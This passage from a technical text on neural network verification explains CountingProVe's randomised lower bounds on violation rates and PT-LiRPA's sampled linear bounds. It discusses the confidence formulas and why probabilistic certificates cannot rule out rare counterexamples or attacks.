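Under verified accuracy, a box with one bad point in a billion counts the same as a box that is half bad, but the violation rate distinguishes them. Where exact counting is too slow, Marzari and colleagues use their randomised method, CountingProVe, to compute a lower bound on the rate.

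CountingProVe first collects a random sample of violating inputs. It splits the box at the median of one input value in this sample, so that each side should contain about half of the violations, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough to count the violations exactly, then doubles that count once for every split.

For the small network with δ = 0.15, suppose one split falls at x2 = 0.5 and the method picks the upper half. Violations fill a quarter of that half, or 12.5 per cent of the original box, and doubling gives the correct rate of 25 per cent. In general the violations don't divide evenly, so the result can be too high or too low, but on average it is right. The method therefore divides the result by a safety factor 2^β. An estimate that is right on average can exceed the true rate by this factor at most a fraction 2^(−β) of the time.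 After t independent repetitions, the lowest result is a valid lower bound with probability at least

1 − 2^(−βt)

With β = 1 and seven repetitions, this is 99.2 per cent. A lower bound on failures can show that a network is bad, but not that it is good. For that, the engineer can apply the method to the acceptable inputs, which gives an upper bound on failures.

If failures are rare, plain sampling gives a similar assurance. If n random inputs from a box all give acceptable outputs, then at least a fraction R of the inputs in the box do too, with confidence 1 − R^n. This is the formula used above for test inputs, with R = 0.97 and n = 100. Establishing that at least 99.9 per cent of a box is acceptable, with 99 per cent confidence, takes 4,603 samples, regardless of how many input dimensions the network has.

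*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses this result in a verifier called PT-LiRPA, which replaces the guaranteed range for each unit with a sampled one. It runs random inputs from the box through the network, records the lowest and highest value at each unit, and calculates linear bounds from these narrower ranges. In a toy network whose lowest output is −33, the CROWN method gives a lower bound of −42 and the sampled version gives −34.4.

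In its simpler form, PT-LiRPA guarantees the bounds only for a share R of the box. The paper applies the formula 1 − R^n to each unit's range, but that formula is exact only for a single bound. Since a range can be wrong at either end, the confidence is really

1 − nR^(n−1) + (n − 1)R^n

With 459 samples and R = 0.99, this is about 94 per cent instead of 99. More samples make up the difference.

A second form of the method is meant to cover the whole box. It widens each range by an amount estimated from the gaps between the most extreme sampled values. If the values thin out gradually towards the edge, the true extreme is probably not far beyond the most extreme sample. The estimate relies on extreme value theory, which holds in the limit of large samples and assumes that the values follow a regular pattern near the edge.

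With 350,000 samples and a stated confidence of at least 99 per cent, this form certified margins up to 3.62 times as large as CROWN's. The largest gain was on a CIFAR-10 network, where the average margin over ten images rose from 0.0024 to 0.0087. On three digit-recognition networks, the margins were 1.4 to 1.9 times as large as those from newer methods such as α-CROWN. The larger margins may well be correct, since CROWN's are often far below the critical ε, but they are not proved.

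A True verdict excludes every counterexample, and a statement about 99.9 per cent of the box does not. Add a unit to the small network that reacts only at the very edge of the square:

y = h1 − h2 + 1,000,000 · ReLU(x1 − 1.099999)

At (1.1, 0.6) the output is 2.2, so the property with δ = 0.25 is False. The extra unit is active on only 0.0005 per cent of the square, and 4,603 random samples would all miss that region about 98 times in 100. At least 99.9 per cent of the square is acceptable, which may be enough for random noise, but not for systematic errors or an attack.

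The stated confidence also applies to one box at a time. If an engineer certifies 100 boxes at 99 per cent confidence each, one of the certificates may well be wrong. For 95 per cent confidence that all 100 are right, each needs about 99.95 per cent. With plain sampling, this only raises the samples needed per box from 4,603 to 7,598. Reaching that confidence is harder with the form of PT-LiRPA that covers the whole box, because its ranges widen as the required confidence rises. In a test on one digit network, its bounds were looser than α-CROWN's proved bounds at confidence levels above 99.5 per cent.
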